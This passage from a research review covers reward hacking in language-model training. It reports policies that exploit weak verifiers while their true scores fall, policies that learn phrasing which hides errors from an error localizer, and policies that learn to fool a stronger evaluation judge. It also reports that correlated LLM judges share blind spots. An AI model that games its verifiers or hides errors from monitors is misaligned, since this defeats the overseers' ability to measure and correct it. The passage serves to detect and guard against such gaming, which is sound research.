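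| Training verifier | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science | HealthBench, best | HealthBench, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.277 |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend | 0.319 (step 350) | 0.316 |

With the weak verifier, the model lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain by the end of training, while its training reward kept rising. The exploitation rate rose similarly in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

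A rising exploitation rate doesn't by itself prove that the policy is learning to exploit the verifier, because as real improvements run out, the same number of mistaken credits makes up a larger share of new credits. The fall in the HealthBench score is stronger evidence, although it comes from one run and another language model graded the answers.

The verifiers most often credited criteria that the answer met only in part, treated unstated content as stated, or accepted a related claim instead of the required one. No single new kind of mistake came to dominate. The proportions hardly changed during training or between verifiers, even though the weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes.

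Outside judges can also miss a problem if they use the training rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, three judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Developers should therefore ask some judges to look for errors without giving them the localizer's instructions or list of error types.

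Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It can therefore help researchers decide when to stop training, though it doesn't identify the errors that remain.

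*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, suggests dividing the gain measured by an outside panel by the gain in the training score. If the training score rises by 0.30 and the panel's score by 0.06, the panel confirms a fifth of the gain. For a localizer, the equivalent is the fall in true errors divided by the fall in flagged errors. In the five-round example, this ratio is 79/88, or about 0.9, which looks healthy even though one kind of error makes up 85% of those that remain. An overall ratio therefore can't replace counts of each kind of error.

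### How independent the judges are

Several judges that agree may only be repeating the same mistake. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items. Each model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority vote of 100 people. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, their average vote is about as informative as that of

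$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 2.18. More judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

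Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.389 between families and about 0.44 within them, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar problem in newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but together they amounted to only 1.4 effective votes. Mixing strong and weak models raised the number of effective votes more than mixing models from different companies. Adding five small open-weight judges to six leading ones raised it from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges alone, so greater independence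 doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. A weaker judge with different weaknesses can still help find blind spots by pointing people to passages worth checking.

The outside judges may also share the localizer's blind spots. This could happen in RLFR, where Gemini both labeled the probes' training data and graded the results. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against reasoning judges also learned to fool a stronger judge reserved for evaluation. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes with a small set of trusted labels. Errors that people find in unflagged text can serve as these labels. If the outside judges miss most of those errors too, a good score from them is weak evidence.

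### Rewriting the outputs

A policy can also learn a style that makes its errors harder for the localizer to detect. To test for this, the developer has another model reword the outputs without changing their content, then runs the localizer again. For example, "20 − 12 = 9" might become "taking 12 from 20 leaves 9". If the localizer flags only the reworded version, the original wording caused the miss.

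The comparison has to include the untrained model's outputs, because rewording may change what the localizer flags in any text. Tiwari and colleagues used rewording in a similar way to show that part of their policy's gain in PRM score came from phrasing. Someone also has to check that the rewording neither repaired errors nor introduced new ones. This test can't reveal errors that the localizer misses however they are worded, so it supplements the random checks.

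### Signs of a learned gap and their innocent explanations

Each sign of a learned gap has at least one other explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | A check that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors fall more slowly than flagged ones | Errors that are hard to find may also be hard to unlearn | Train with the true error locations |
| One kind makes up a growing share of errors | It fell too, but other kinds fell faster | Count errors per output |
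| One kind becomes more common per output | Outputs got longer, or the policy attempts steps it used to skip | Count errors per step or claim on the same prompts |
| Recall falls within one kind | The remaining errors are subtler | Have people rate how difficult the errors are to detect |
| Outside judges see less improvement than the localizer | They dislike the new style or grade other qualities | Have people review the disagreements |

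The first row is the hardest to resolve. In RLFR, for example, the false claims that the monitor missed fell more slowly than those it caught. Uneven recall could explain this, but another possible explanation is that obscure facts are harder both for a probe to judge and for a policy to learn.

### The same training with true error locations

The most direct way to separate these explanations is to train again with a mask that marks every real error, keeping the starting model, prompts, outcome reward, number of steps and everything else the same. If a kind of error persists in this run too, it is hard to learn to avoid, but if it nearly disappears, the localizer's mistakes were the reason it persisted in the original run.

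Another run can separate the effect of uneven recall from the effect of low overall recall. It starts with the true locations and removes flags at random until overall recall matches the localizer's. If the localizer also raises false alarms, this run needs the same number, placed at random. In the five-round example, where training removes half of the flagged errors in each round, the three runs would end as follows.

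| Kind of error | At the start | True locations | Random misses | Localizer with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 19 | 81 | 30 |
| B | 400 | 13 | 54 | 178 |

Of the 178 remaining B errors, 13 would remain even with perfect flags. The localizer's low overall recall accounts for another 41, and its blind spot accounts for the other 124. If B errors were simply hard to unlearn, many would also remain in the first run.

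A run with entirely random flags shows how much of the change is unrelated to finding errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, so this baseline has to use the same model as the main run. Each version also needs several random seeds, because variation between runs can be as large as the difference between versions.

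The main difficulty is getting the true error locations. The policy writes new outputs throughout training, so labeling its early outputs isn't enough. A program can supply the locations for arithmetic, logic puzzles and other tasks where it can check every step. For factual text, people would have to label outputs during a short run on a small set of prompts. A stronger critic would cost less than human labelers, but if it misses the same errors as the localizer, the gap will appear in both runs, as if those errors were just hard to learn to avoid.

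A less demanding version of the test keeps the localizer and adds true flags only for the suspected kind of error. A comparison run adds the same number of true flags for other kinds of error. If the suspected kind declines much more in the first run than in the second, the missing flags were at least part of the cause.
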